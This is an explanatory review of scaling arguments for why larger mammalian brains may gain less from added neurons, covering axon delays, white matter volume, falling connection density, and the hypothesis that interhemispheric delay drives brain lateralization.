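# Theoretical arguments that larger brains face diminishing returns

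## What changes when a brain grows

Several neuroscientists and engineers have argued that a brain gains less and less from growing, because its parts lie further apart, the wires between them take up more room, and signals arrive later. Mammals offer a wide range of brain sizes on which to test this. The heaviest brains have more than 100,000 times the mass of the lightest, according to Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*. In some models, each added gram improves performance less than the one before, while in others there is a best size, past which a bigger brain would perform worse.

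### Cells and wires

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre, the axon, and the signal passes to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Shorter branching fibres, the dendrites, collect incoming signals.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 count of four men's brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that a sample of four is consistent with a population average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, puts the average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent, whose group made the later count, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) but advised caution in using it. The dispute matters little here, because much of the algebra is meant to give only the right power of ten.

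About 16 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer sheet, though the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion. Each cortical neuron receives roughly 7,000 axon terminals, according to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*. Even if every terminal came from a different cell, a neuron would receive direct input from only about one in two million of the other cortical neurons. This fraction, the connection density, falls in larger brains because neurons there don't have more synapses to match the larger number of neurons. Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* that human neurons have on average no more synapses than mouse neurons.

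Connecting fibres take up most of the brain's volume. *Brain Size and Number of Neurons* (Braitenberg, 2001) reports measurements from the mouse cortex in which fibres make up about 72% of the volume, while cell bodies and blood vessels together make up less than 14%. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) puts the total length of connections in the human brain at more than 100,000 km.

The brain's gray matter holds the cell bodies, the synapses and the short local fibres. Its white matter holds the long axons that run between distant regions. In large brains, most of these axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. By Hofman's figures, cortical gray matter fills about half of the human brain and white matter about 35%. White matter takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Zhang and Sejnowski, in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*,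 attributed this to the longer fibres needed to connect distant areas.

### Thickness and speed

The time a signal spends in an axon, its conduction delay, is the axon's length divided by the signal's speed. Speed depends heavily on the axon's thickness. A pulse advances by charging the next stretch of membrane, and the charging current meets less internal resistance in a thicker axon. The review *Mechanisms of sodium channel clustering and its influence on axonal impulse conduction* explains that in an axon without myelin, speed rises roughly as the square root of the diameter.

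In myelinated axons, speed instead rises roughly in proportion to diameter. The myelin sheath has small gaps at regular intervals, and the axon regenerates the pulse only at these gaps, so the signal in effect jumps from one to the next. Schmidt and Knösche (2019), in *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons*, trace the computational evidence for the linear relationship between speed and diameter to an early simulation, where it held provided that the insulated segments lengthened along with the diameter. They add that some experiments suggest the relationship is slightly curved.

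With s for speed and d for diameter, the two rules are:

- unmyelinated axon: s ≈ β√d
- myelinated axon: s ≈ Bd

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, use β ≈ 1 for bare axons and B ≈ 5 for myelinated ones, with speed in metres per second and diameter in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). With these values, a bare axon carries signals at 1 m/s if it is 1 micrometre thick and at 2 m/s if it is 4 micrometres thick. Myelinated axons of the same diameters carry them at 5 and 20 m/s.

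Most real axons in the human cortex's white matter are thinner than that. Ruthig and colleagues measured nearly 400,000 of them under an electron microscope. The median diameter was 0.76 micrometres in the corpus callosum, the bridge between the two hemispheres, and 0.61 in the short fibres that link neighbouring areas. They used a standard formula to estimate median speeds of 3.4 and 2.7 m/s. At the lower speed, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to travel along a 4 cm fibre between the movement and touch areas, compared with roughly 1 millisecond to cross a synapse. The exact medians are somewhat uncertain because the donors were 60 to 78 years old and the tissue had partly degraded before fixation, but the gap is wide enough to show that most of the delay over such distances comes from travel along the axon.

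Thick fibres take up space in proportion to the square of their diameter, and Ruthig and colleagues point out that these fibres consume energy even when they carry no signal.

### Doubling every length

Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, and the density of neurons stays the same. It has 8 times the volume and 8 times as many neurons, and the distance between any two regions has doubled. If each neuron keeps its long axon, that axon must be twice as long, and it must conduct signals twice as fast for them to arrive in the same time as before. The table gives the consequences under each speed rule.

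| Quantity | Myelinated: grows by | Unmyelinated: grows by |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one axon | 2 | 2 |
| Speed needed | 2 | 2 |
| Diameter needed | 2 | 4 |
| Volume of one axon | 8 | 32 |
| Number of axons | 8 | 8 |
| Volume of all axons | 64 | 256 |

Even under the more lenient rule, axon volume grows 64-fold when the brain grows 8-fold. If white matter took up 35% of the original brain, as it does in humans, it would now need about 22 times the volume of the entire original brain, but the enlarged brain is only 8 times as large as the original.

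Could the brain simply swell to make space? Swelling pushes the regions further apart, which calls for still longer and thicker axons. Let w be the white matter's share of the original brain, treated as if it were all myelinated axon, and let V be the final volume as a multiple of the original. The rest of the tissue needs 8(1 − w). Each axon grows in length and thickness by the cube root of V, hence V-fold in volume, and there are 8 times as many of them. So

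V = 8(1 − w) + 8wV, which gives V = 8(1 − w) / (1 − 8w).

Hofman puts white matter at 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain, so an 8-fold gain in neurons would require about a 26-fold gain in volume. As white matter's share, w, approaches one eighth, the required gain in volume grows without limit. Above one eighth, where the human brain lies, no gain in volume would be enough, because the axons would need more space than the whole brain has, however large it grew.

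Wen and Chklovskii reach a similar barrier by a different route. They take N neurons, each with one long myelinated axon of diameter D, and ignore everything else in the brain. The volume is then about N × L × D², where L is the typical axon length, and L is also about the width of the brain, the cube root of its volume. Solving for L gives D√N. The delay is L divided by the speed BD, and the diameter cancels:

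delay ≈ √N / B.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also enlarge the brain, and the longer distances exactly cancel the gain in speed. The delay is about 20 milliseconds with 10 billion neurons, roughly the number in the human cortex, and 0.6 milliseconds with a mouse's 10 million. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and they are lower bounds because local wiring also takes up space. An 8-fold increase in neurons raises the minimum delay by a factor of 2.8.

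### Connections, compactness or speed

A growing brain has to make trade-offs, and the easiest to calculate is the volume it would need to keep every neuron directly connected to every other. Braitenberg calculated this volume by assuming that each connection has its own fibre with a cross-section of one square micrometre. The number of fibres grows as the square of the number of neurons, and the fibres also lengthen as the brain expands, so the volume grows as the cube of the number of neurons. A thousand neurons would fit into about a third of a cubic millimetre, but a mouse's 10 million would need 350 cubic metres, and 10 billion would need 350 cubic kilometres.

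Neurons need less wire when they share it, since one branching axon passes close to many dendrites. Wen and Chklovskii calculated the delay for a network in which every neuron's wires come close enough to every other's to form a synapse. Very thin wires conduct slowly, while very thick ones enlarge the network faster than they speed up signals, because local wires mostly lack myelin and their speed grows only as the square root of their diameter. The delay is shortest at an intermediate thickness, where wires and synapses take up comparable volumes, but it still grows as the two-thirds power of the number of neurons. If delays in a local circuit can be at most a millisecond, the circuit is limited to around 10,000 neurons, roughly one cortical column, a small block of cortex whose cells work closely together. The whole human cortex wired in this way would have delays of seconds.

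Real cortex combines dense local wiring with a few long axons, which keeps the path length (the average number of synapses on the shortest route between two neurons) low with a small fraction of the wiring otherwise needed. Wen and Chklovskii use this combination to explain why white matter is separate from gray matter. If thick long-distance axons ran through gray matter, they would push the local wires apart and delay their signals, and thickening the local wires could not make up for the delay.

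How much neuron density falls as brains grow varies between animals. In another of Braitenberg's models, the total fibre length per neuron grows in proportion to the brain's width, so brain volume rises as the 1.5 power of the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel's cell counts show almost exactly that power in rodents and their relatives, where a brain with ten times the neurons is 32 times as large. In primates, brain mass rises almost in proportion to the number of neurons, so the constant density assumed in the doubling example fits primates fairly well but rodents poorly.

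Braitenberg also found the model's absolute numbers encouraging, since it predicted that 10 billion neurons would fill a cube 10 cm on a side. That agreement depended on the neuron count. For 86 billion neurons, the same formula gives 25 litres, while a real human brain is about 1.4 litres. However, most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where fibres stay short regardless of brain size. For the 16 billion neurons in the cortex alone, the formula gives 2 litres, which is reasonably close for such a crude model.

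Long-distance signals must also generally take longer to arrive in larger brains. To keep delays constant, axons would have to thicken in proportion to brain width, but *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* cites several anatomical studies in which they do not. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, average axon diameter in white matter rises only weakly with brain volume, and the thickest 5% of axons account for most of the increase.

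It is less clear how much harm the longer delays do. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* attributes the thin, slow axons of large brains partly to lack of space, but adds that long delays may be "by no means just a necessary evil". Braitenberg points out that large animals also move more slowly. If a limb swings like a pendulum, its period grows as the square root of body length, while brain width grows as the two-thirds power of body length. An animal twice as long would have delays about 1.6 times as long and limb swings about 1.4 times as long, so its delays would increase only slightly more than its limb movements slow down.

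### Diminishing and negative returns

The literature often conflates diminishing returns with negative returns. Under diminishing returns, each added neuron contributes less than the one before, but total capacity still rises. Under negative returns, added neurons lower the total, so capacity peaks at some brain size. Rising delays and falling connection density make diminishing returns plausible. Returns become negative only if new neurons reduce the contribution of all the existing neurons by more than they add themselves.

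Which of the two follows depends on what "capacity" means, even when the anatomy is the same, and each author defines it differently. In the delay formula above, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the delay. If capacity is the amount of information that synapses can store, and each neuron keeps the same number of synapses, capacity quadruples and returns do not diminish. If it is the number of long-distance signals that can arrive per second, with each neuron waiting for one signal to land before it sends the next, capacity only doubles. If it is the number of sequential brain-wide steps that can be completed before a predator strikes, capacity halves, and each added neuron reduces it from the start.

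Hofman's review places the brain's "maximum processing capacity" at about 3,500 cubic centimetres and describes larger brains as less efficient. Falling efficiency alone does not establish a maximum, because total capacity can keep rising as efficiency falls. *Network efficiency in autism spectrum disorder and its relation to brain overgrowth* makes the milder claim that a larger brain has more computational power, "but at hugely increased cost". Braitenberg expects groups of neurons that fire together to have more members in a larger brain, which would let it handle more complex concepts. Counting signals per second would not measure this benefit.

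Wen and Chklovskii treat both rich connections and short delays as good for a brain, but concede that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. They therefore fix the number of connections and look for the layout with the shortest delay. This method can be used to compare designs for a brain of a given size, but not to determine which size is best.

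## Ringo's model: each neuron reaches a smaller share of the brain

The idea that connection density should fall as brains grow, because this saves axon length, appeared around 1990, well before Wen and Chklovskii's work. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, traces it to Stevens (1989), in *How Cortical Interconnectedness Varies with Network Size*, and to Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*. Charvet (2017) also names Deacon (1990) as an early proponent of the view that changes in brain size change the wiring.

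### The price of a constant share

Suppose a brain has N neurons with k synapses each. A neuron can contact at most k of the N − 1 others, so the connection density is at most k/(N − 1), and lower if several synapses land on the same partner. If k stays the same while N grows 8-fold, density falls to about an eighth. To prevent this, each neuron would need about 8 times as many synapses, so the brain would need about 64 times as many.

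Ringo built an explicit model of this problem and concluded that "percent connectedness", his term for connection density, must fall as a brain grows. Otherwise, a large fraction of any increase in size would go into maintaining the connections, and the longer axons would slow computation.

The algebra in Murre and Sturdy (1995), in *The connectivity of the brain*, gives an idea of the volumes involved. They place neurons on a regular grid with spacing x and let each axon, with cross-section s, run past all its targets in turn. To reach every neuron, an axon must have length Nx, so N axons have a total volume of sN²x. The model brain contains nothing but fibres, so this must equal the volume of the grid, Nx³. Hence x = √(sN), and

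V = N × (sN)^1.5, which grows as N^2.5.

If each axon reaches only a fixed fraction of the other neurons, the brain needs proportionally less volume, but that volume still grows as N^2.5, where N is the number of neurons. In Murre and Sturdy's example, a one-litre brain would need more than 15 litres with three times the neurons and 181 litres with eight times. At the old volume per neuron, eight times the neurons would need only 8 litres, so about 96% of the added volume would serve only to keep each axon reaching the same fraction of neurons.

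Braitenberg calculated that 10 billion fully connected neurons would occupy 350 cubic kilometres. When all of a neuron's targets share one axon in this way, the volume falls to a hundredth of a cubic kilometre, which is still 10 million cubic metres.

Murre and Sturdy also calculated volumes for patterns that need less wiring. In one, each neuron's axon runs to a fixed number of sites scattered through the brain and branches locally at each. In another, each neuron contacts only a fixed number of near neighbours. The table shows what happens under each pattern when the number of neurons grows 8-fold. If axons keep their thickness, delays across the brain grow in proportion to its width.

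| Each neuron contacts | Volume grows as | Volume multiplies by | Width multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of all neurons | N^2.5 | 181 | 5.7 |
| A fixed number of scattered sites | N^1.5 | 23 | 2.8 |
| A fixed number of near neighbours | N | 8 | 2 |

Real brains grow far less than they would if each neuron connected to a fixed fraction of the others. In Herculano-Houzel's data, rodent brains follow the N^1.5 rule, and primate brains grow almost in proportion to their number of neurons. If the model is roughly right, primates could add neurons this compactly only by keeping most of the new wiring short. Murre and Sturdy concluded that random wiring would be extremely inefficient in a human brain but might be feasible in a mouse's cortex, so the wiring pattern may have to change as brains grow.

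### From mouse to human

With 7,000 synapses, a neuron in the mouse cortex could contact at most one in 1,400 of the other neurons, which number about 10 million. In the human cortex, which has 16 billion neurons, the same number of synapses would make that maximum share about 1,600 times smaller. Across the published range of human neuron counts, the factor would be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,100.

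This calculation assumes that each neuron has the same number of synapses in both species. If human neurons have fewer, which Ruthig and colleagues' comparison does not rule out, the true factor is higher.

Karbowski instead takes the number of synapses per cubic millimetre of gray matter to be the same in all mammals, citing among other work a comparison of hedgehog and monkey. The number of synapses per neuron therefore depends on how densely the neurons are packed. He estimates that in large, folded brains the number of cortical neurons grows as the 0.9 power of gray matter volume. Synapses per neuron then grow as the 0.1 power, and connection density, which is synapses per neuron divided by the number of neurons, falls as the 0.8 power. A human brain has about 615 times the volume of a rat's, so on these estimates it has nearly twice as many synapses per neuron and a connection density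 about 170 times lower.

Combined with Herculano-Houzel's counts, Karbowski's assumption gives very different results for rodents and primates. In rodents, a tenfold gain in neurons gives each one 3.2 times as much tissue and room for proportionally more synapses, so connection density falls to about a third of its earlier value. In primates, volume per neuron barely changes, so connection density falls almost tenfold. These counts cover whole brains and the cortex may differ somewhat, but a constant number of synapses per neuron looks like a fair approximation for primates and a poor one for rodents.

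### Connections between areas

Anatomists divide the cortex into areas with different functions, such as touch and movement. Two areas can be directly linked even if hardly any of their neurons contact each other, so the fraction of linked areas need not fall as fast as the fraction of linked neurons.

Karbowski calculated how this fraction should change with brain size. He divides each area into modules of about 0.1 square millimetres, or roughly a thousand neurons, each of which sends a bundle of axons somewhere else in the cortex. Two areas count as linked if at least one module in the first reaches the second. If m is the expected number of modules that do so, the fraction of linked pairs is

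Q ≈ 1 − e^(−m), where m is proportional to (L/K)².

Here L is the average length of axons in white matter and K is the number of areas. Longer axons can reach more of the cortical sheet. With more areas, each area has fewer modules, and each bundle is less likely to end in any particular area.

Karbowski uses a count in 11 species from Changizi (2001), in which the number of areas grows as the 0.4 power of gray matter volume. If axon length grows at the same rate, Q doesn't depend on brain size. In Karbowski's own estimates, axon length grows more slowly, as the 0.26 power, and Q falls from 0.30 in the mouse to 0.08 in humans, a factor of 3.8, compared with more than a thousand for individual neurons. His formulas also imply about 15 areas in each mouse hemisphere and about 310 in each human one. The average area would then have about 5 partners in the mouse and about 24 in humans, so areas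 gain partners even as the fraction they reach falls.

The estimate is fragile because direct measurements of axon length existed only for the mouse. Karbowski calculated the lengths for rat, cat and macaque mostly by applying his own formula in reverse to published maps of connections, and the human value is an extrapolation. The result also depends on where anatomists draw the borders between areas. He gets a Q of 0.13 from the measured mouse lengths if the hemisphere has 24 areas, but 0.71 to 0.89 if it has 6 to 8.

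Q also doesn't measure how strong a link is, and a direct link between two areas in a large brain may well be weak. Neuroscience News' *Neural Networks* describes a study in *PLOS Biology* that found common principles of organisation in rodent and primate cortex but much weaker long-distance connections in primates. Connections from a single module also spread less widely in the larger brain. In the mouse, a patch of 0.1 square millimetres projects to about 12% of the hemisphere's cortex, while the figure Karbowski gives for the macaque is 1 to 2%.

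Karbowski explains the decline as a compromise. An ideal brain, he suggests, would gain areas as fast as possible as it grew, while keeping both Q and the delay between areas constant. By his formula, the ratio of white to gray matter is proportional to

V^(−0.1) × K³ × Q^1.5 / (delay)²,

where V is gray matter volume. In the ideal brain, a tenfold increase in gray matter would raise this ratio almost 13-fold. In real mammals it only about doubles. They save the space by letting delays grow by about 60% and Q fall by about half, again for a tenfold increase. Karbowski concludes that large brains probably sacrifice some computational power to limit their size and running costs.

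Charvet reports a related trend in which neurons increasingly connect within their own major region as brains get bigger. Her regions are large, such as the whole cortex or the cerebellum, so cortical areas could still have many links to one another. She also notes that there is little direct evidence on how wiring patterns evolved.

Hänggi and colleagues tested Ringo's idea within a single species in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*. According to the blog Science Over a Cuppa, they scanned 69 men and 69 women, with an average age in the mid-twenties, and compared the white matter within each hemisphere with the white matter connecting the two. The volume within hemispheres correlated strongly with total brain volume (0.765), while the volume between them correlated only weakly (0.299). People with larger brains therefore had relatively less wiring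 between the hemispheres, which is consistent with Ringo's argument.

However, white matter within the hemispheres makes up a good part of total brain volume, so some of its stronger correlation with brain size is automatic. White matter volume also depends on the length and thickness of axons, not just their number. In men alone, the volume between hemispheres did not vary with brain size, and the overall trend reversed among the very smallest and very largest brains. The result fits Ringo's prediction, but it provides little evidence about the connection density of individual neurons.

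### How many steps from one neuron to another

Connection density counts only direct contacts, but signals can also pass through other neurons on the way. In a randomly wired network, a neuron reaches k others in one step, about k² in two and about k³ in three. A signal can reach the whole network after L steps, where k^L = N. The path length is therefore roughly

L ≈ log N / log k.

With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the path length is 2.5 for 10 billion neurons and 2.7 for 80 billion. With the figures used above for mouse and human cortex, it rises from 1.8 to 2.7, so a 1,600-fold fall in density adds less than one step. This is the main counterargument to the concern about falling density, and it would be decisive if random wiring were practical in brains.

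Connecting neurons only to their neighbours takes much less wiring, but paths across the brain then have many steps. If the cortical neurons were packed into a cube, each in contact with its 7,000 nearest neighbours, one step would cover about 12 times the spacing between neurons. Two randomly chosen neurons would be about 12 steps apart in the mouse and about 140 in humans.

A small-world network combines dense local wiring with a few long-range shortcuts. Suppose each human neuron in the cube swaps one of its 7,000 local connections for a long axon to a random place. A signal first spreads to about 7,000 neighbours, whose long axons lead to 7,000 scattered places. Local spread from there reaches 49 million neurons, whose long axons lead to 49 million more places. One more local step could reach more neurons than the cortex has. Changing one connection in 7,000 therefore cuts the number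 of steps from 140 to five, because every neuron can use its neighbours' long axons.

Braitenberg proposed a more orderly design of this kind. He divided N neurons into √N compartments of √N neurons each. Each neuron in a compartment sends one long fibre to a different compartment, so every compartment has a direct link to every other. A brain with 10 billion neurons would have 100,000 compartments of 100,000 neurons each, and its long fibres would take up only about 350 cubic centimetres. With 16 billion neurons, the fibres would take up about 700 cubic centimetres, not far from the roughly 500 cubic centimetres of white matter in a human brain. Braitenberg also noted that his compartments would be about 1 mm across in humans and 0.17 mm in mice, similar in size to the cortical columns that physiologists had described.

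The actual layout is less uniform than this. The commentary *Principles of brain connectivity organization* (2006) describes a hierarchy of clusters in which most wiring is short, but processing paths are short too. It attributes this structure partly to brains growing larger during evolution. Karbowski estimates that the path length between whole areas is 1.9 in the rat, 1.7 in the cat and 2.0 in the macaque, which shows no clear trend with brain size.

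Karbowski also cites much longer paths between individual neurons, with 5 steps in smooth brains and 10 or 11 in folded ones, but these are limits for infinitely large brains. In his scaling for folded brains, log N eventually grows about nine times as fast as log k, so the path-length formula tends towards 9, close to his 10 or 11. Because real neurons already have thousands of synapses, a brain would have to be astronomically larger than any animal's before its path length came near this limit.

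A network can have short paths and still communicate poorly. In the small-world example, each long axon serves its own neuron and thousands of neighbours, and it can't carry all their messages separately at the same time. Path length measures the number of steps a message needs, not how many messages can travel at once. It also doesn't measure time directly, although engineers at BT Laboratories used it to estimate a brain's response time.

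### Would more long-range wiring help?

*How the flow and processing of information shapes the cerebrum* (de Lussanet, 2014) argues that adding long-distance links to relieve any crowding among them in large brains would make the flow of information less efficient.

His model treats local and long-range wiring like two electrical resistors side by side, where more current flows through the one with lower resistance. The resistance of the long-range route grows as the square of its length, because a longer axon must be thicker to deliver its signal in the same time, and its cross-section grows as the square of its thickness. Measurements on the optic tract suggest that the thicker axon carries no more information. The resistance of the local route is the same in all brains, and de Lussanet expresses it as a length, t.

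The share of information that takes the long-range route is then

t² / (t² + T²),

where T is the volume of the cerebrum (the large, folded upper part of the brain) divided by its outer surface. De Lussanet estimated t by fitting the model to the volume and cortical surface of 45 mammal species. The best value was 3.6 mm, and with this single adjustable number the model accounted for 99.5% of the variation, compared with 98% for an ordinary power law with two.

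With this value, long-range wiring would carry about 95% of the information in a small cerebrum of 200 cubic millimetres, but only about 6% in one of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, a size within the human range. The two routes carry equal shares at about 18,000 cubic millimetres. De Lussanet therefore describes the largest cerebrums as "a communicating cluster of local processing centers". Humans fit the general curve less well than other mammals. The value that fits them best is 4.8 mm, which he takes as a sign that local networks play an even larger part in people.

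The good fit only weakly supports his claim about extra wiring. His data describe the shapes of brains and contain no measurements of information flow. When he replaced the squared resistance with one that grows in proportion to length, the model still accounted for 99.5% of the variation, so the shapes barely test the squared relationship, the assumption his argument most depends on. Correctly predicting the size of a cerebrum also does not prove that it would work worse with different wiring.

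The space that additional long axons take up is a better-established drawback. At some point it must outweigh the benefit of the links they add, but de Lussanet's model doesn't show where that point is, and it is unclear whether real brains have reached it.

### A loss or a sound design?

A neuron with 7,000 synapses still has 7,000 in a larger brain. Its share falls only because there are more neurons it could contact. Any capacity that depends on the total number of synapses, such as storage, therefore still grows in proportion to the number of neurons, even as the density falls.

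Larger brains lose something when a task requires direct contact between arbitrary pairs of neurons, because the number of possible pairs grows as N² while the number of direct contacts grows only as N. As brains grow, such tasks must rely more on intermediate neurons and shared long-distance routes. Larger brains can reduce this need if each region does a job that requires mostly local information. Ringo himself suggested that larger brains may therefore tend to be more specialised, and *Time is of the essence* (1994) extends the idea to the two hemispheres.

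Full connection is also a poor standard for judging a brain, since the wiring wouldn't fit even in a mouse's skull. Compared with layouts that would fit, sparse wiring with shortcuts looks like a sound design, because it keeps paths short with very little wire. Karbowski's findings that larger brains have weaker links between areas and longer delays are better evidence of diminishing returns than the shrinking share of neurons each neuron reaches, because a large brain still needs long-distance communication. But his estimates depend on axon lengths for only four species, and nobody has measured how much the weaker links reduce performance.

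## Delay between the hemispheres as a cause of specialization

The corpus callosum is the main direct route between the two halves of the brain, and its axons get longer as the brain gets wider. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty, Demeter and Simard argued that signals in a large brain take too long to cross the corpus callosum for the hemispheres to share fast, detailed work. They concluded that each such task is better done within one hemisphere, so the two halves specialize. An example of this specialization, also called lateralization, is human speech, which depends mostly on the left hemisphere.

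### Why repeated crossings matter

The conjecture starts from the thinness of callosal axons, most of which are less than 1 micrometre across in humans. Ringo and his co-authors estimated that a signal in an average myelinated axon would take more than 25 milliseconds to travel from one temporal lobe to the other.

A single delay of that size might be tolerable, but some computations require groups of neurons to exchange signals repeatedly until their activity settles on an answer. Six exchanges across the callosum would take at least 150 milliseconds in travel time alone. The thick axons could carry a simple signal sooner, but there are too few of them to carry a detailed one, so the conjecture covers only tasks that require both speed and detail.

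This explains why a fast task should sit in one hemisphere, but not why a whole family of tasks should sit in the same one. The conjecture's explanation is that related tasks probably share some neurons, so they end up on the same side. Ringo and his co-authors predicted that elephants and whales, with their large brains, would also have highly specialized hemispheres.

The table shows the delay for axons of different diameters, assuming that each runs 12 cm from one temporal lobe to the other and conducts at Wen and Chklovskii's 5 m/s per micrometre of diameter. It includes Ruthig and colleagues' median callosal diameter, 0.76 micrometres.

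| Diameter (micrometres) | Speed (m/s) | One crossing (ms) | Cross-section relative to median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 48 | 0.4 |
| 0.76 | 3.8 | 32 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 45 | 2.7 | 140 |

Ruthig and colleagues' own formula gives the median axon a slightly lower speed, 3.4 m/s, and so a crossing time of 35 milliseconds. The thickest axon in the table is as thick as the thickest that *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports from human tissue, though that one lay in a tract within a single hemisphere. An axon this thick takes up as much space as 140 median axons, so a brain doesn't have room for many.

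A task with a limit of 100 milliseconds leaves time for three crossings by median axons and almost none for processing between them. Some recognition is even faster. When a person or monkey can barely recognize a briefly shown image, neurons in the visual part of the temporal lobe may fire for as little as 30 milliseconds, about the time of one crossing.

Funnell et al. (2003) cite a finding that people are better at detecting gaps of 2 to 8 milliseconds in a noise when they listen with the right ear, which sends its signals mainly to the left hemisphere. Signals take longer than this to cross between the hemispheres, but if every axon had the same delay, the gap would arrive later and otherwise unchanged. However, signals in axons 0.76 and 1 micrometre wide would arrive 8 milliseconds apart, enough to blur even the longest of these gaps. This makes it plausible that precise timing is best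 handled within one hemisphere, but it doesn't explain why the left is better at it. Funnell et al. also note that some researchers warn against inferring specialization from such differences in behaviour.

### The simulation

Ringo and his co-authors also used a simulation to test whether delay makes two halves of a network work more independently. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013) describe and re-examine this simulation in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*, and Cipollini (2014) gives further details in *A unified hypothesis of visual asymmetry, interhemispheric communication, and their typical development*.

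Each artificial network had a left and a right half, joined by connections that represented the callosum. A signal took one time step to travel along a connection within a half. It took one step to cross between the halves in some networks and ten in others. If ten steps represent 25 milliseconds, one step represents 2.5 milliseconds.

Each network learned to produce a particular string of binary values in response to each input string. Both halves of the network received the same input and fed a shared set of output units. Depending on the network, it had 15 to 75 steps to answer, or roughly 40 to 190 milliseconds on the conversion above. An output unit counted as correct if its value was within 0.5 of its target, either +1 or −1.

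After training, the experimenters cut the connections between the halves and measured performance again. A large drop meant that the halves had depended on each other. Among networks with only 15 to 30 steps, those with slow connections performed better after the cut than those with fast ones, so their halves had worked more independently. By about 35 steps, both kinds performed at chance after the cut. Ringo and his colleagues concluded that slow connections make the halves independent when there is too little time for several exchanges between them.

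Cipollini and Cottrell found a simpler explanation. When they shifted the fast networks' results nine steps later, the curves for the fast and slow networks matched. Nine steps is exactly how much longer a signal takes to cross once between the halves of a slow network. If the halves had needed several exchanges in turn, the slow networks should have lagged by nine steps for each one. Cipollini adds that signals in such a network flow continuously, so neither half has to wait for a reply before sending more.

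The reanalysis removes support for the claim about repeated crossings, but not for a weaker version of the conjecture. A fixed lag still matters if an animal must respond before the other hemisphere's signal arrives. How often that happens depends partly on how predictable the input is, because a hemisphere can send a prediction early enough to arrive when needed. The simulated network could not do this at the start of a task, because each input arrived without warning.

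The design had other weaknesses. Because the halves shared output units, training made them depend on each other even without a callosum. Cipollini and Cottrell confirmed this by running a version with no connections between the halves, in which neither half could do the task alone. Both halves also received the same inputs, so the task never required them to exchange information. Most importantly, the simulation measured independence, not specialization, and two independent halves could learn to do the same job.

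In their own model, Cipollini and Cottrell kept the delay fixed and made the crossing signals less reliable. They trained 25 networks without noise and 25 with noise that averaged about 2% of a unit's activity. The noisy networks relied much less on the crossing connections for patterns that one half could solve alone. Cipollini and Cottrell propose that something similar happens in early life, when many callosal axons are thinner than 0.5 micrometres, lack myelin and carry signals with variable timing. In Cipollini's later experiments, however, this independence between the halves did not produce specialization either. Brain size would still be part of an explanation based on unreliable timing, because longer axons have longer and more variable delays.

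### Callosal axons across primates

The conjecture would fail if larger brains had callosal axons thick enough to keep delays constant. Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues compared these axons in macaques, chimpanzees and humans in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009). Axon diameter rose slightly from macaque to chimpanzee, because chimpanzees had more large axons, but it did not rise from chimpanzee to human. The expected delay between the hemispheres therefore doubles from macaque to human, and the range of delays roughly triples.

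A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so it is about 1.4 times as wide. If the axons are equally thick, signals should take about 1.4 times as long to cross between the hemispheres.

Delays also differ between parts of the callosum. Caminiti and colleagues found that the axons connecting areas for movement, touch and vision are thicker than those connecting the prefrontal areas or the parietal areas. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, published in 2025, describes a similar pattern in humans and other primates. If delay drives specialization, its effect should be strongest where the axons are thin.

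*The corpus callosum in primates* (Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues, 2015) compared primates whose brain masses differed 97-fold. It estimated that signals take 11 to 38 milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres along median axons, and at most 3 to 9 milliseconds along the fastest 5%. A 97-fold difference in mass means about a 4.6-fold difference in width. If the smallest brain had the shortest delay and the largest brain the longest, thicker axons offset only about a third of the delay that the extra distance would otherwise have added for median axons.

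The callosum also gets smaller relative to the cortex it connects as brains get larger. *Corpus Callosum Size*, from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, describes brain scans of 11 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. Larger brains had a callosum with a larger cross-section, but it increased proportionally less than the surface of the cortex. Humans had the smallest callosum for their brain size.

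The wiring plan alone could produce this apparent evidence that large brains avoid slow connections. Callosal axons mostly link each area to its mirror image in the other hemisphere. Karbowski estimates that an area has about 5 partners within its own hemisphere in mice and 24 in humans. If it has one partner across the callosum in both species, the share of its links that cross falls from a sixth to a twenty-fifth, even though no callosal link has weakened. Cipollini likewise attributes the callosum's relative decline to links between areas multiplying within each hemisphere but not across the midline.

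### Are larger brains more asymmetric?

If delay is a major cause of specialization, species with larger brains should be more lopsided. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, using published data on limb preference in 28 species, from mice to humans. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

On average, about 30% of individuals in a species had no preference for either limb. The conjecture predicts that this share should be smaller in species with larger brains, but Ocklenburg and colleagues found no significant relationship with brain mass (p = 0.53). Larger-brained species did have more right-sided individuals and fewer left-sided ones. An analysis of neuron counts, available for 17 of the species, showed the same pattern.

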